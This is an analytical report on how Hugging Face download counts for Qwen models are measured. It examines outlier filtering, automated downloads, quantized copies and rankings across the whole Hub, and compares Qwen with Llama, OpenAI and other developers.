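Lambert and Brand identified suspicious days in the older data with a standard statistical rule based on the interquartile range. The following daily downloads are invented. They are in thousands, for 11 days, from lowest to highest:

80, 90, 100, 100, 110, 115, 120, 140, 140, 150, 600

The middle half of the values runs from 100 to 140, so the interquartile range is 40. Lambert and Brand multiply this range by 2.5, which gives 100 here. In the usual form of the rule, a value is an outlier if it is more than that distance below or above the middle half. The limits are therefore 0 and 240, and only the day with 600,000 downloads falls outside them.

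Removing that day reduces the total from 1,745,000 to 1,145,000, or by about a third. Replacing it with the median, 115,000, would instead give a total of 1,260,000. *The ATOM Report* does not specify which method was used. Statisticians more often multiply the range by 1.5, which would have set the upper limit at 200,000, so multiplying by 2.5 treats fewer days as outliers.

The filter applies only to the data up to July 2025. If a faulty script had requested a Qwen model millions of times in one day in December 2025, the 87.5 million would still include those downloads. The filter would probably have removed them if the same thing had happened a year earlier.

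Growth across the summer of 2025 may therefore look somewhat faster than it was, because the data exclude the highest peaks from the earlier months but not from the later ones. *The ATOM Report* gives a sixfold increase in downloads of all tracked models between March 2025 and March 2026, an unknown part of which may come from the change in method. The change does not affect the rise in Qwen's downloads between December and February, since both months are unfiltered.

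Outsiders can check some of this work because the list of tracked models and the Hub's counters are public. But the counters show only current values, so checking the December 2025 figure requires daily records from that time. The older figures are harder to check because Hugging Face supplied them privately.

Lambert also has a stake in how people read the results. He started the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models) to encourage investment in open language models in the United States. In Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*, he presented it as a response to the country's declining position relative to China. A large Chinese lead supports both his argument and Alibaba's marketing. This is no reason to think the figures are wrong, and Interconnects has been more open about their weaknesses than the outlets that reported them.

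### When Qwen overtook Llama

*The ATOM Report* dates Qwen's lead over Llama to September 2025, when Qwen had 325.4 million downloads and Llama had 323.7 million. Under the report's rule for dates, these are the totals on 1 September. Xinhua's wording, "by October 2025", is consistent with this.

| Date | Qwen, all-time | Llama, all-time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | 325.4 million | 323.7 million |
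| 1 January 2026 | 635 to 701 million (estimate) | Not given |
| 1 February 2026 | 788.5 million (calculated) | Not given |
| 1 March 2026 | 942.1 million | 476.0 million |

The September figures also provide a rough check on the January estimate. If the estimate is right, Qwen gained between 310 million and 376 million downloads in the last four months of 2025. December accounts for 87.5 million of these, so downloads averaged between 74 million and 96 million a month from September through November. That is close to the December level, so the estimate doesn't require a sudden jump.

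Qwen led Llama by only 1.7 million downloads on 1 September. In June 2026 the Hub's counter for a single Qwen model fell by that much in five days, so the date when Qwen overtook Llama is reliable only as an approximation. In the six months after 1 September, Qwen gained an average of 103 million downloads a month and Llama gained 25 million. At those rates, Qwen would have overtaken Llama only about three weeks later even if the filter had wrongly removed 50 million of Llama's older downloads.

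By March 2026 Qwen had almost twice as many downloads as Llama, a gap far too large for a correction of that size to reverse. But both totals include automated downloads, so Qwen did not necessarily have twice as many users.

### Two totals for the tracked models

*The ATOM Report* gives two different download totals for all the models it tracks, over roughly the same period. The description of the method gives "over 3 billion" between November 2023 and March 2026, while the results give 2.04 billion by March 2026. Alibaba's later claim of three billion downloads is a separate figure for Qwen alone.

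The lower total is the sum of the report's figures for three regions: 1.15 billion for China, 723 million for the United States and 163 million for Europe. Lambert and Brand do not explain why the higher total is a billion larger. It may include downloads that they filtered out of the older data, or downloads of models from developers they did not assign to a region. It may also come from a later reading of the counters.

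Qwen's 942.1 million downloads are 46 percent of the lower total, 2.04 billion, but 31 percent of the higher one, 3 billion. The lower total is safer to use here because it appears alongside the Qwen figure in the report's results. If the higher total includes downloads that Lambert and Brand had filtered out, some of those would be Qwen's, and 31 percent would be too low.

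## Three small Qwen models and the automated requests they attract

Three small models account for 37 percent of the downloads of Qwen's most popular repositories. *The ATOM Report*'s top-ten lists by model size include 27 Qwen repositories, which had 1.32 billion all-time downloads by 23 May 2026. Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, which answers questions about images as well as text, had 206.8 million of those downloads, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had 175 million and Qwen3-0.6B had 108 million.

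The total for 27 repositories is higher than the 942.1 million that the same report gives for the whole family in March. Growth could account for most of the difference, because Qwen gained 153.6 million downloads in February alone. The lists may also use the Hub's counters without the outlier filter.

### Downloads by size

Adding up the lists gives these totals, in millions of downloads:

| Parameters | Qwen | All other developers | Largest other developer |
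|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 185.9 | 113.0 | Google, 54.0 |
| 1 to 5 billion | 681.4 | 163.0 | Meta, 163.0 |
| 7 to 9 billion | 291.6 | 357.9 | Meta, 267.9 |
| 10 to 50 billion | 111.0 | 164.8 | OpenAI, 68.3 |
| 50 to 100 billion | 28.1 | 58.8 | Meta, 47.9 |
| 100 to 250 billion | 15.4 | 62.7 | OpenAI, 37.8 |
| Over 250 billion | 3.8 | 115.4 | DeepSeek, 71.3 |
| Total | 1,317.2 | 1,035.6 | Meta, 536.7 |

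Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for 88 percent of Qwen's downloads in these lists and 61 percent of everyone else's. Their share across all 70 models in the lists is 76 percent, close to the roughly 75 percent that *The ATOM Report* gives for the roughly 1,500 models on the tracked list, so the 70 seem to represent the whole tracked list fairly well. Because Qwen depends on small models more than its rivals do, anything that raises the counts of small models helps Qwen most.

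### Why small models collect requests

An automated pull is a counted request from a script, test system or server, with no person choosing the model at that moment. Small models receive these requests partly because they run on almost any hardware. The most downloaded of the three needs at least 3 GB of memory, according to *Qwen3 VL 2B* from LM Studio, a program for ordinary personal computers.

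Some automated requests come from software tests. Many projects use continuous integration, a system that runs the project's tests whenever a developer proposes a change. A test might load a model, generate one sentence and check that nothing crashed. The sentence doesn't have to be good, so developers choose a model that loads quickly. The tests often run on fresh cloud machines, each of which may download the model again.

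*The ATOM Report* suggests that this effect is stronger for models with an unusual design, because developers may test support for a new series by loading only its smallest model. That model would then receive all the requests from those tests.

Researchers also use small Qwen models for reinforcement learning, in which a program has a model attempt problems and trains it on a score for each attempt. They repeat the training with different settings, and each run takes less time and computing power with a small model. The program may start a separate process for each graphics chip. If every process loads the model itself, 20 runs on a machine with eight chips send at least 160 counted requests. Nobody has published a count of the requests that come from this kind of training.

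Tutorials add requests in a similar way. Their writers choose a model that every reader can run, and readers copy the command without comparing models first. These requests are still partly a human choice, because each reader decides to run the command. But the same command often ends up in a script that runs every night.

### Software that loads these models

vLLM, a widely used program for running models on servers, provides some of the clearest evidence. vLLM's documentation names Qwen3-0.6B as the model its server loads if the user doesn't specify one. In an older version, described in Red Hat's *Complete list of vLLM server arguments*, the default was opt-125m, a small language model from Meta.

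The download counts for opt-125m show how much traffic a model can attract this way. *ABLE* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) lists counts for most of the 239 language models it compares. The counts are undated but far below the all-time totals, so they are presumably 30-day counts. Meta's opt-125m had 4.24 million downloads, while opt-350m, the next size up in the same series, had 100,491. Small size alone can't explain this 42-to-1 gap, since in Pythia, a series of research models from EleutherAI, the smallest model had 137,323 downloads and the next had 89,343.

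*Economies of Open Intelligence* attributes opt-125m's download count to vLLM's tests, which downloaded the model automatically although hardly anyone used it. Qwen3-0.6B had 8.29 million downloads in Wang and colleagues' list. If being vLLM's default model brought it as many requests as opt-125m received, those requests would account for about half of its downloads. This is only a rough estimate, because other software may load either model.

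An older version of vLLM's beginner tutorial uses Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in its first command for starting a server. The model had 175 million downloads in May, compared with 42.9 million for the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and 89.4 million for the larger 3B version. If low cost were the main reason for its downloads, the 0.5B model should have had the most. Because vLLM is popular, the tutorial could explain some of the difference, but it seems unlikely to account for tens of millions of downloads on its own.

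The software company Red Hat uses Qwen3-0.6B as the example in a course on vLLM. The course shows students the command that starts the model but tells them this step has already been done. If the course sets up a fresh machine for each class or student, it may download the model before anyone opens the lesson.

### The scale of one test system

*Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026) describes how large a single project's tests can be. In June 2026, vLLM's developers merged 1,918 changes, and their tests used 13 million minutes of machine time. The project runs its tests hundreds of times a day, with hundreds of jobs in each run, and most jobs use smaller models. Each rented machine runs one job and then shuts down.

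If "hundreds" means 200 in both cases, there were 40,000 jobs a day, or 1.2 million in June. Each job would then average about 11 minutes, which is plausible. If each job sent one counted request, vLLM's tests would add about 1.2 million downloads a month.

The real number could be much lower. Some jobs test pieces of code that don't need a model from the Hub. The project also downloads each model once to shared storage in each group of machines, where later jobs read it. Those jobs add to the count only if they still check the Hub for updates. Luu doesn't say whether they check, or which small models the tests use.

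Even the higher estimate is less than 1 percent of Qwen's 153.6 million downloads in February, and vLLM's tests also cover many other models. Producing most of Qwen's total would therefore take many large systems or many thousands of small ones. That is possible. Luu reports 5.6 million installations of vLLM a month through Python's package installer, and each can load models outside the project's own tests.

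### Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct

Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct has the most downloads of the three, and its count is the hardest to explain. Alibaba released it in October 2025, and by late May it had 206.8 million downloads, an average of almost a million a day. The 4B model in the same series is missing from the top ten for its size group, so if Lambert and Brand track it, it had at most 39.4 million downloads, less than a fifth as many.

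People running the model at home can't account for much of this. LM Studio lists 938,900 downloads for its version of the 2B model, about 1/220 of the Hub's figure. Ollama, another program for running models on personal computers, lists 2.8 million for all six sizes of Qwen3-VL combined. These counts are undated and may follow different rules from the Hub's, but different rules are unlikely to produce a gap this large.

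Tests of the new design could partly explain this, since the 2B model is the smallest in the series. But the previous generation doesn't show the same pattern. Its smallest vision model in the lists, Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, had 80 million downloads, only slightly more than the 7B version's 64.6 million.

The downloads could also come from companies that process images in bulk. One user on Qwen's page for the model describes running it on security camera feeds, and the page offers ready-made commands for four kinds of software. A company that starts extra servers whenever more images arrive might load the model thousands of times a day. Those downloads would reflect real use, but the count would depend on how often servers start and would be a poor measure of how many images they process. None of the titles in the page's list of discussions mentions the download count.

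### The automated share

There is no public figure for the share of Qwen's downloads that are automated. *The ATOM Report* lists test systems, bots and repeated pulls as reasons downloads overstate active use, especially for small models, but does not estimate how much they add to the counts. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025), which discusses ways to choose between models, gives a similar warning without a number.

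*Economies of Open Intelligence* comes closest, because its researchers had access to Hugging Face's internal records. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day. They excluded downloads after a model's first year because they found that outdated software keeps loading older models without meaningful use.

With this method, small Qwen models no longer lead. The study ranks models created between August 2024 and August 2025, including Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-0.6B. DeepSeek-R1 comes first, with 2.8 percent of downloads. Neither Qwen model is in the top ten, where tenth place has 0.8 percent. The only Qwen model in the top ten is a compressed copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct from another publisher. DeepSeek's own repositories have 9.6 percent of downloads and Qwen's have 4.6 percent, although Qwen had far more downloads than DeepSeek in the raw counts for language models.

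This is good evidence that repeated requests from the same users make up a large part of Qwen's raw total. It doesn't show how much of that total is automated, because the method also removes a person's second download of the day and keeps one automated download per user. The study ends before Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct came out, so it doesn't cover the model with the largest of the three totals.

Likes provide another comparison, since a user normally has to press a button to like a model. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared likes with 30-day downloads for 66,909 models on the Hub. They found a rank correlation of 0.36, where 1 would mean that both measures put the models in the same order. They call this a moderate association and note that downloads include automated retrievals. The mismatch also arises because likes build up over a model's whole life, so an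 old model can keep thousands after most people have stopped downloading it.

### The question of deliberate inflation

There is no public evidence that Alibaba, or anyone acting for it, has deliberately inflated Qwen's downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* uses the term "inauthentic downloads" for downloads by software that loads models without really using them, and does not accuse any developer of fraud.

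Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had 50.5 million downloads within 30 days of its release, according to *Relative Adoption Metric (RAM)* (Lambert, 2026). It raised the average for the top ten models in its size group from 0.57 million to 5.51 million. *The ATOM Report*, which filters out suspicious days in its older data, puts total downloads for all Chinese models by March 2025 at only 97 million, so the filter may have removed much of the model's first-month downloads. Lambert treats the model as an outlier and does not suggest a cause.

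*The ATOM Report* attributes an unusual peak in derivative models on the Hub in June 2024 mostly to spam, but does not say who was responsible. That peak was in the number of models published, so it is not evidence about downloads of Qwen's own repositories.

The example of opt-125m supports an innocent explanation for Qwen's high counts. The model still receives millions of requests a month, though Meta has little to gain from inflating the count of such an old and limited model. vLLM's developers and Red Hat also chose small Qwen models for their own software and teaching. Ordinary automation can clearly produce very high counts, but this doesn't prove that it produced all of Qwen's. Checking that would require the request logs, which aren't public.

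### Many sizes in one family

Alibaba also gains downloads by releasing the same generation of Qwen in many sizes. A developer choosing a model for a laptop might try Qwen3 at 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and keep only the 4B version, which adds at least five downloads to Qwen's total. If the developer also tries both sizes of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight series, that adds two to OpenAI's total.

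Automation multiplies the difference in downloads. If the developer runs the comparison automatically every night on a fresh machine, Qwen gains at least 150 downloads in a 30-day month and OpenAI gains 60. Researchers who study how a model's ability changes with size make similar comparisons, and a family with many closely related sizes is ideal for them.

The Qwen3 generation alone has 66 models, according to *The ATOM Report*. In the report's lists of popular models, Qwen's 27 average 48.8 million downloads each, Meta's 16 average 33.5 million and OpenAI's two average 53.1 million. Qwen's average is slightly lower than OpenAI's, but its total is more than twelve times OpenAI's total.

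Some of this advantage reflects real adoption. A company that needs one model for a phone and another for a server can use Qwen for both, while a developer that releases only large models can't supply the one for the phone. But the family total also includes downloads by people who tried five models and kept one, and the Hub's public counts don't distinguish the two cases.

### Whether small models create Qwen's lead

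*The ATOM Report* provides a partial test of whether Qwen leads only because automated systems keep loading its small models. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters had 32.9 million downloads, including their quantized variants, about as many as OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Z.ai, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had together. Without those six Qwen models, Qwen would still have had 120.7 million downloads, compared with 71.2 million for eight rival organisations.

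This doesn't settle the matter, because the 120.7 million still includes Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct and many other small models. A tougher test is to remove every model under 10 billion parameters, for Qwen and its rivals alike. The all-time counts in the May lists then look like this:

| Developer | All listed models | Only those of 10 billion parameters or more |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1,317.2 million | 158.3 million |
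| Meta | 536.7 million | 105.8 million |
| OpenAI | 106.1 million | 106.1 million |
| DeepSeek | 100.6 million | 100.6 million |
| Eight rivals combined | 895.0 million | 374.1 million |

Without small models, Qwen still has more downloads than any other developer, but only about 1.5 times as many as the next one, down from about 2.5 times. It also goes from having more downloads than the eight rivals combined to having less than half as many.

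Qwen loses first place above 50 billion parameters. *The ATOM Report* says Qwen has a significant lead in every size class except the largest, but the report's own lists show Meta ahead between 50 and 100 billion parameters and OpenAI ahead between 100 and 250 billion. Less popular Qwen models outside the lists may narrow these gaps.

Removing all small models overcorrects for automation, since many people use them. It also removes human downloads of rivals' small models, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had 152.4 million downloads. Automated systems load those models too, so discounting only Qwen's would be unfair.

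In the February figures, Qwen's lead over the eight rivals combined would disappear if 54 percent of its downloads were automated and none of theirs were. If 30 percent of the rivals' downloads were automated, Qwen's share would have to be about 68 percent. Neither is impossible, given how far Qwen falls in the study that counts each user once a day. To fall behind Meta alone, Qwen would need a much higher automated share, because Meta had only part of the rivals' 71.2 million downloads.

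### The Relative Adoption Metric

Lambert and Brand have their own remedy for the dominance of small models, the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM). It compares a model with popular models of similar size at the same age:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

D is the number of downloads that model m had t days after its release. C₁₀ is the tenth-highest number at that age among up to 20 popular models in the same size group, b. A score of 1 means the model has C₁₀ downloads, and a score of 5 means it has five times as many. The seven size groups are those in the first table above, and the ages run from 7 days to a year. If C₁₀ would fall at a later age because fewer models are old enough to include, Lambert and Brand keep the earlier, higher value.

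Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS 120B are useful to compare because they had similar downloads after one and two months. The report gives the cutoffs for Qwen3.5-4B, and dividing GPT-OSS 120B's downloads by its score gives its approximate cutoffs.

| Days after release | Qwen3.5-4B: downloads / cutoff | Score | GPT-OSS 120B: downloads / cutoff | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 166,000 / 24,000 | 6.97 | 429,000 / 22,000 | 19.19 |
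| 30 | 2.4 million / 500,000 | 4.80 | 2.7 million / 206,000 | 13.09 |
| 60 | 6.3 million / 1.5 million | 4.09 | 6.5 million / 475,000 | 13.68 |

Thirty days after launch, Qwen3.5-4B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B were only 300,000 downloads apart, but GPT-OSS 120B scores nearly three times as high because large models normally have far fewer downloads. Both launches were strong for the models' sizes, and GPT-OSS 120B's was exceptional.

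RAM corrects for size and age, and it scores models one at a time, so a family gains nothing from having many sizes. Using tenth place as the denominator also prevents one extreme model from distorting the comparison. Lambert's first version, from January 2026, used the median of the top ten instead. GPT-OSS 120B scored 40 at 90 days in that version and 21.68 in the later one, for about the same 10 million downloads. Both the formula and the reference models had changed, so RAM scores, like download counts, need to be reported with a date.

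The metric can't distinguish automated downloads from human choices. If a program makes one 4B model its default, that model's score rises as if millions of people had chosen it. The cutoff also includes automated requests, which cancels some of the effect, but only if similar models receive them at similar rates. Qwen3-0.6B and opt-125m show that these rates often differ.

Older Qwen models also affect the standard RAM uses to score new ones. Qwen holds seven of the ten places in the May list for models with 1 to 5 billion parameters, so RAM compares Qwen3.5-4B largely with older Qwen models. If automated systems raised the early download counts of those older models, they also raised the cutoff, and a new Qwen model with the same number of real users would get a lower score.

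## Quantized copies of Qwen and whose total they count toward

A popular Qwen model can have hundreds of quantized copies on the Hub, each with its own download count. In late August 2026 the Hub listed 860 quantized copies of Qwen3.8-27B, then a new model with 27 billion parameters, according to the page for one of them, VIDraft's *Qwen3.8-27B-FP8*. Downloads of a quantized copy count toward the account that published it, so Alibaba's total includes its own quantized versions but not other people's.

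### Official and third-party copies

Alibaba publishes quantized versions of many Qwen models in several formats:

- FP8 stores parameters as 8-bit floating-point numbers and mainly suits servers with recent graphics chips.
- AWQ and GPTQ usually store them in 4 bits. AWQ protects the parameters that affect the output most, while GPTQ adjusts later parameters to make up for the rounding of earlier ones.
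- GGUF is the single-file format for personal computers.

The Hub counts downloads of the first three in the same way as the original's, but has its separate rule for GGUF files.

People outside Alibaba publish nearly all GGUF copies of Qwen models. Hugging Face's summer 2026 report found 28,531 of these conversions, of which Qwen had published 54, or 0.2 percent, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). The best-known outside publishers include Unsloth, which makes software for training models, and the accounts bartowski and mradermacher. LM Studio also has a community account for quantized models.

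People make their own quantized copies even when an official one exists, often to suit different hardware. *Qwen3.8 27B FP8 dynamic* describes a community version that takes about 37 GB, compared with 55.6 GB for the original. Alibaba's own FP8 version needs Nvidia's Hopper chips or newer to use vLLM's fast routine. The community version scales the numbers differently to avoid this requirement.

Alibaba also helps some of these publishers. Unsloth thanks Qwen for "day zero access" to the Qwen3.8 models, which presumably let it prepare quantized copies for release day. These copies make the models easier to run, but their downloads count toward Unsloth's account.

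Outside copies matter most for people who want to run very large models on limited hardware. The largest Qwen3.8 model has 2.4 trillion parameters and takes 4.9 TB at full precision. Unsloth's smallest version takes 397 GB, which is too big for an ordinary laptop but could fit in the memory of a single large server. According to The AI Wire, Hugging Face's report says that trillion-parameter models reach users through llama.cpp, an open-source program that runs GGUF files. GGUF copies now exist for models of up to about 2.8 trillion parameters.

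### Qwen3-8B counted three ways

Download counts exist for several copies of Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba released in April 2025. The original had 63 million all-time downloads by 23 May 2026, according to *The ATOM Report*. That averages 4.85 million per 30 days over about 13 such periods.

PromptLayer's model directory gives May 2026 figures for the copies on three pages, *Qwen3-8B-AWQ*, *Qwen3-8B-FP8* and *Qwen3-8B-GGUF*. The GGUF page covers a copy by Maziyar Panahi, who publishes GGUF versions of many models. Qwen's own GGUF repository showed 328,833 downloads for the month to 23 August. The smallest count in the table comes from *Qwen 3*, a collection by ggml-org, the organisation behind llama.cpp.

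| Repository | Publisher | Downloads in 30 days | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alibaba | 4.85 million (average) | April 2025 to May 2026 |
| Qwen3-8B-AWQ | Alibaba | 1.8 million | May 2026 |
| Qwen3-8B-FP8 | Alibaba | 380,000 | May 2026 |
| Qwen3-8B-GGUF | Alibaba | 328,833 | August 2026 |
| Qwen3-8B-GGUF | Maziyar Panahi | 189,000 | May 2026 |
| Qwen3-8B-GGUF | ggml-org | 1,220 | March 2026 |

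These figures give three possible totals for a month:

1. The original alone has 4.85 million downloads.
2. All official versions together have about 7.4 million, or 52 percent more.
3. Adding the two outside copies brings the total to about 7.5 million.

The second total is what this model contributes to Alibaba's account. The third is a minimum for all copies, because it leaves out those published by Unsloth, bartowski and many smaller publishers.

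The 52 percent is only a rough figure because the dates differ. Qwen's downloads grew quickly over the period, so the original's monthly downloads were probably above their average by May 2026. If it had 8 million downloads a month by then, the official copies would add 31 percent.

PromptLayer describes the directory's figures as downloads since release, but they are probably 30-day counts. PromptLayer's pages list much the same information as the Hub's API, which gives the 30-day count by default. It would also be odd for the FP8 version to have only 380,000 downloads after more than a year when the official GGUF version had nearly that many in one month. If PromptLayer's description is right, the official copies add only about 4 percent to the original's all-time total.

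There is a good download count for the original Qwen3.8-27B but not for its main copies. Qwen's page showed 6,712,160 downloads for the month to 9 September 2026. To match that, the 860 copies would have needed an average of about 7,800 downloads each. Many had far fewer, such as VIDraft's copy, which had 23.

A few popular copies probably account for most of the rest. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-27B-GGUF* is the most liked GGUF repository of all time, according to a post there by one of its publishers. In its discussions, many people ask which version fits a graphics card with 12 or 16 GB of memory and compare its speed on their own machines. This is much better evidence that people chose a model than the original repositories usually offer.

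### When the copy is more popular than the original

For very large models, downloads of the original version can be a poor guide to the model's popularity. In *The ATOM Report*'s May 2026 lists of the most downloaded models, the FP8 version of Z.ai's GLM-5 had 7.9 million downloads. The original GLM-5 was not in the top ten for its size, and the tenth-place model had 3.8 million. If the report tracks the original GLM-5, the FP8 version had more than twice as many downloads as the original.

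A quantized copy of one Qwen model also seems to have had more downloads than the original. With 3.5 million downloads, the FP8 version of Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 made the top ten for its size, but the original did not. The weights of a 235-billion-parameter model take up about 470 GB of memory at 16 bits and 235 GB at 8 bits, so most companies have a good reason to choose the 8-bit version.

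Counting only originals would therefore understate large models more than small ones. It would also be unfair to a developer that offers an official FP8 version, since people who use that version would not be counted.

### What the published counts include

People who publish download figures have made different choices about quantized copies:

| Count | Alibaba's quantized versions | Other people's copies |
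|---|---|---|
| Download count on the original's page | Left out | Left out |
| *Four weeks of open weights* | Left out | Left out |
| Top-ten lists in *The ATOM Report* | Listed separately | None listed |
| Size-adjusted scores in *The ATOM Report* | Added to the original | Apparently left out |
| Total for Alibaba's account | Included | Left out |

*Four weeks of open weights* (2026), a summary of fifteen notable releases in June and July, gives 4.3 million downloads over 30 days for "canonical repos only", meaning the main repository for each model.

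*The ATOM Report* adds the downloads of the different weight formats in an official release when calculating its size-adjusted scores. This is sensible because the scores are meant to measure interest in a model, whichever version people download. The report does not specify who published the quantized variants in its comparison of six small Qwen3 models with six rival companies.

When it counts derivatives, however, the report leaves out GGUF copies and copies in MLX, a format for Apple computers, because these are mostly the same model repackaged. Including them would favour small, popular models. The exclusion doesn't affect the download totals.

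Quantized copies can also shift credit for derivatives away from the original developer. In a report passage quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face ranks Unsloth as the third-largest source of derivative models, after Qwen and Google. This is probably because many people train their own models from an Unsloth copy and list that copy as the base model. Some of these copies are of Qwen models, but the new model's label leads first to Unsloth.

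China Daily does not specify whether the large totals from August 2026 include copies by other publishers. It reports that Hugging Face's figure of about 2.045 billion downloads for Qwen models in 2026 covers only the Hub, while Alibaba's figure of more than 3 billion covers all platforms.

### The share that goes to other publishers

The best estimate of how many downloads go to outside publishers is from *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (Bourdois, October 2025). Among those 50 publishers, individuals offering quantized copies had 15.6 percent of all-time downloads of models above 1 billion parameters, compared with 20 percent for Alibaba and 23.2 percent for Meta.

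That size range had about 2.66 billion downloads, so the 15.6 percent is roughly 415 million, compared with 531 million for Alibaba. The 15.6 percent matches the combined share of two publishers, Maziyar Panahi (11.1 percent) and TheBloke (4.5 percent), so it appears to leave out Unsloth, bartowski, mradermacher and LM Studio's community account, which were also in the top 50.

The method may have missed other copies too. Bourdois usually worked out a model's size from weights stored in safetensors, a common file format that GGUF repositories often don't include. Bourdois filled in missing sizes by hand only for the 1,000 most downloaded models. Models of unknown size had 1.1 billion downloads. If many of these were GGUF copies of large models, the true share for outside publishers could be well above 15.6 percent.

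However, these copies include other developers' models as well as Qwen's. TheBloke has published no new models since 2024, and his most popular copy is of phi-2, a small Microsoft model. About a fifth of the downloads under Panahi's name are of medical models from the group OpenMed, so not all of his share is for quantized copies.

Bourdois suggests that developers could get these downloads themselves by publishing quantized versions on the day they release a model. There is some support for this in the case of Qwen3-8B, where Alibaba's GGUF version had more downloads in a month than Panahi's, though the counts are three months apart. But Panahi's copy still had 189,000 downloads, so an official version does not remove the demand for others. People may prefer a publisher they already know, or want a level of precision that the official repository doesn't offer, such as 2-bit. Alibaba's has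 five levels, the lowest of which is 4-bit.

### Ollama and LM Studio

Many people get quantized models through a program such as Ollama or LM Studio, which downloads the model and lets them chat with it, so they never visit the Hub.

Ollama has its own model library. The command "ollama run qwen3:8b" fetches the model from that library, so the Hub's count does not change. Ollama can also fetch models from the Hub if the user gives a Hub address. Qwen's page for the GGUF version of Qwen3-8B has a ready-made command for this, as does Unsloth's page for its copy of Qwen3.8-27B. The Hub counts these downloads toward Alibaba's total in the first case and Unsloth's in the second.

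Ollama publishes its own download counts, which it calls pulls, and combines all sizes of a model into one count. It downloads a model only if the model is not already on the computer, so restarting a saved model does not add a pull. Its counts are probably closer to the number of installations than the Hub's are. A person who downloads a model on two computers adds two pulls.

Adding Ollama's pulls would change the Hub's figures for Qwen3-VL very little. All 2.8 million pulls for the series equal about 1 percent of the Hub's May 2026 count for the 2B version alone. The proportion may be quite different for models that people more often run at home.

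Comparing Qwen with its rivals is harder. traeai's *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's announcement of its report, ranks Qwen first for running models locally and Google's Gemma second. It gives no numbers and describes the lead as one of performance, which doesn't show that Qwen has more users. It is weak evidence about Ollama in particular.

LM Studio downloads models from the Hub, so when someone uses it to install a model from LM Studio's community account, the Hub counts the download for that account. LM Studio also shows download counts on its own website, including 33 for one user's listing of Qwen3-8B. Adding these counts to the Hub's could therefore count the same download twice, whereas pulls from Ollama's library are separate.

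Some copies have no download counter. According to a post on Unsloth's page for Qwen3.8-27B, GGUF versions are available by torrent, which lets users send files directly to each other.

### Whether the copies inflate or understate Qwen's total

The download total for Alibaba's account understates how often people download Qwen in any form. It includes downloads of the official versions but not of the far larger number of quantized copies published by others, and it excludes downloads from Ollama's library.

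Including other publishers' quantized copies of Qwen could easily raise Alibaba's total by 10 percent or more. If Qwen copies made up 20 percent of Panahi's downloads in October 2025, the same as Alibaba's share of all downloads of models above 1 billion parameters, they would add 59 million to Alibaba's 531 million. That is an increase of 11 percent from one publisher, and others would add more.

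Qwen's total should include downloads of its official quantized versions. Someone who downloads only the AWQ version of Qwen3-8B has downloaded a Qwen model, and the original model's count does not include that download.

The copies inflate the total if people read it as a number of users, because one person may try several versions before settling on one. People also download a copy again when its publisher releases an improved version, as Unsloth did for its Qwen3.8-27B files in November 2026. Including every copy in Qwen's total would give a better count of downloads but add more of these repeats.

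Other developers also lose downloads to outside publishers. If Qwen's total included every quantized copy of its models, the totals for Meta, Google and Microsoft would have to include copies of theirs, and Qwen's lead might not grow.

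## Qwen's place when every model on the Hub is ranked

The rankings that put Qwen first mostly compare language models with one another. The Hub also holds speech recognisers, image classifiers and search models, and some of these have far more downloads than any Qwen model. As of October 2025, Qwen accounted for only about 1 percent of all downloads ever counted on the Hub.

### The most downloaded publishers

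Bourdois collected the all-time counts of 2.13 million models on 1 October 2025 for *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face*. They came to 45.4 billion downloads, of which the 50 leading publishers had 36.5 billion, or 80 percent. Bourdois combined accounts that belong to the same organisation, so Google's total includes the separate account for BERT, a language model from 2018. The first twelve publishers were:

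| Rank | Publisher | Main source of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | BERT, a text encoder (64%) |
| 2 | Meta | RoBERTa text encoders (48%); Llama has 9% |
| 3 | sentence-transformers, a German research group | Text encoders for search |
| 4 | Hugging Face | Image models (52%) and a smaller BERT (45%) |
| 5 | OpenAI | CLIP, which matches images with text, and Whisper, which transcribes speech |
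| 6 | MIT | One sound classifier (99%) |
| 7 | Microsoft | Many kinds of model |
| 8 | Jonatas Grosman, an individual | Speech recognition |
| 9 | Pyannote | Models that detect who is speaking when |
| 10 | Falcons.ai | One detector of explicit images (99%) |
| 11 | BAAI, a Chinese research institute | Text encoders for search |
| 12 | Alibaba | Qwen (82%) |

Alibaba is the highest-ranked publisher whose downloads come mostly from text-generation models. Grosman, four places higher, had about 300 followers on the Hub and had not published a new model for three years.

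According to Bourdois, Qwen had about as many downloads as a group of older models that turn one text into another, which had 1.4 percent of the 50 publishers' downloads. From this we estimate that Qwen had about 510 million downloads, or 1.1 percent of the 45.4 billion. The tracked list behind the January claim gives roughly 400 to 420 million for the same date, which is reasonably close given that it leaves out some Qwen models.

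Alibaba's low rank has a lot to do with size. Bourdois could determine the size of models that accounted for 97 percent of the 50 publishers' downloads. Among these, the shares were:

| Parameters | Share of downloads |
|---|---|
| Under 100 million | 40.2% |
| Under 200 million | 69.8% |
| Under 500 million | 86.3% |
| Under 1 billion | 92.5% |

Qwen3-0.6B is small for a language model, but 86 percent of these downloads went to even smaller models. Models under 100 million parameters from Chinese publishers had 130 million downloads, compared with 7.05 billion for those from American publishers. Among models above 1 billion parameters, Bourdois expected Alibaba to overtake Meta by the end of November 2025, based on a straight-line projection from ten days of growth.

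### What encoders do

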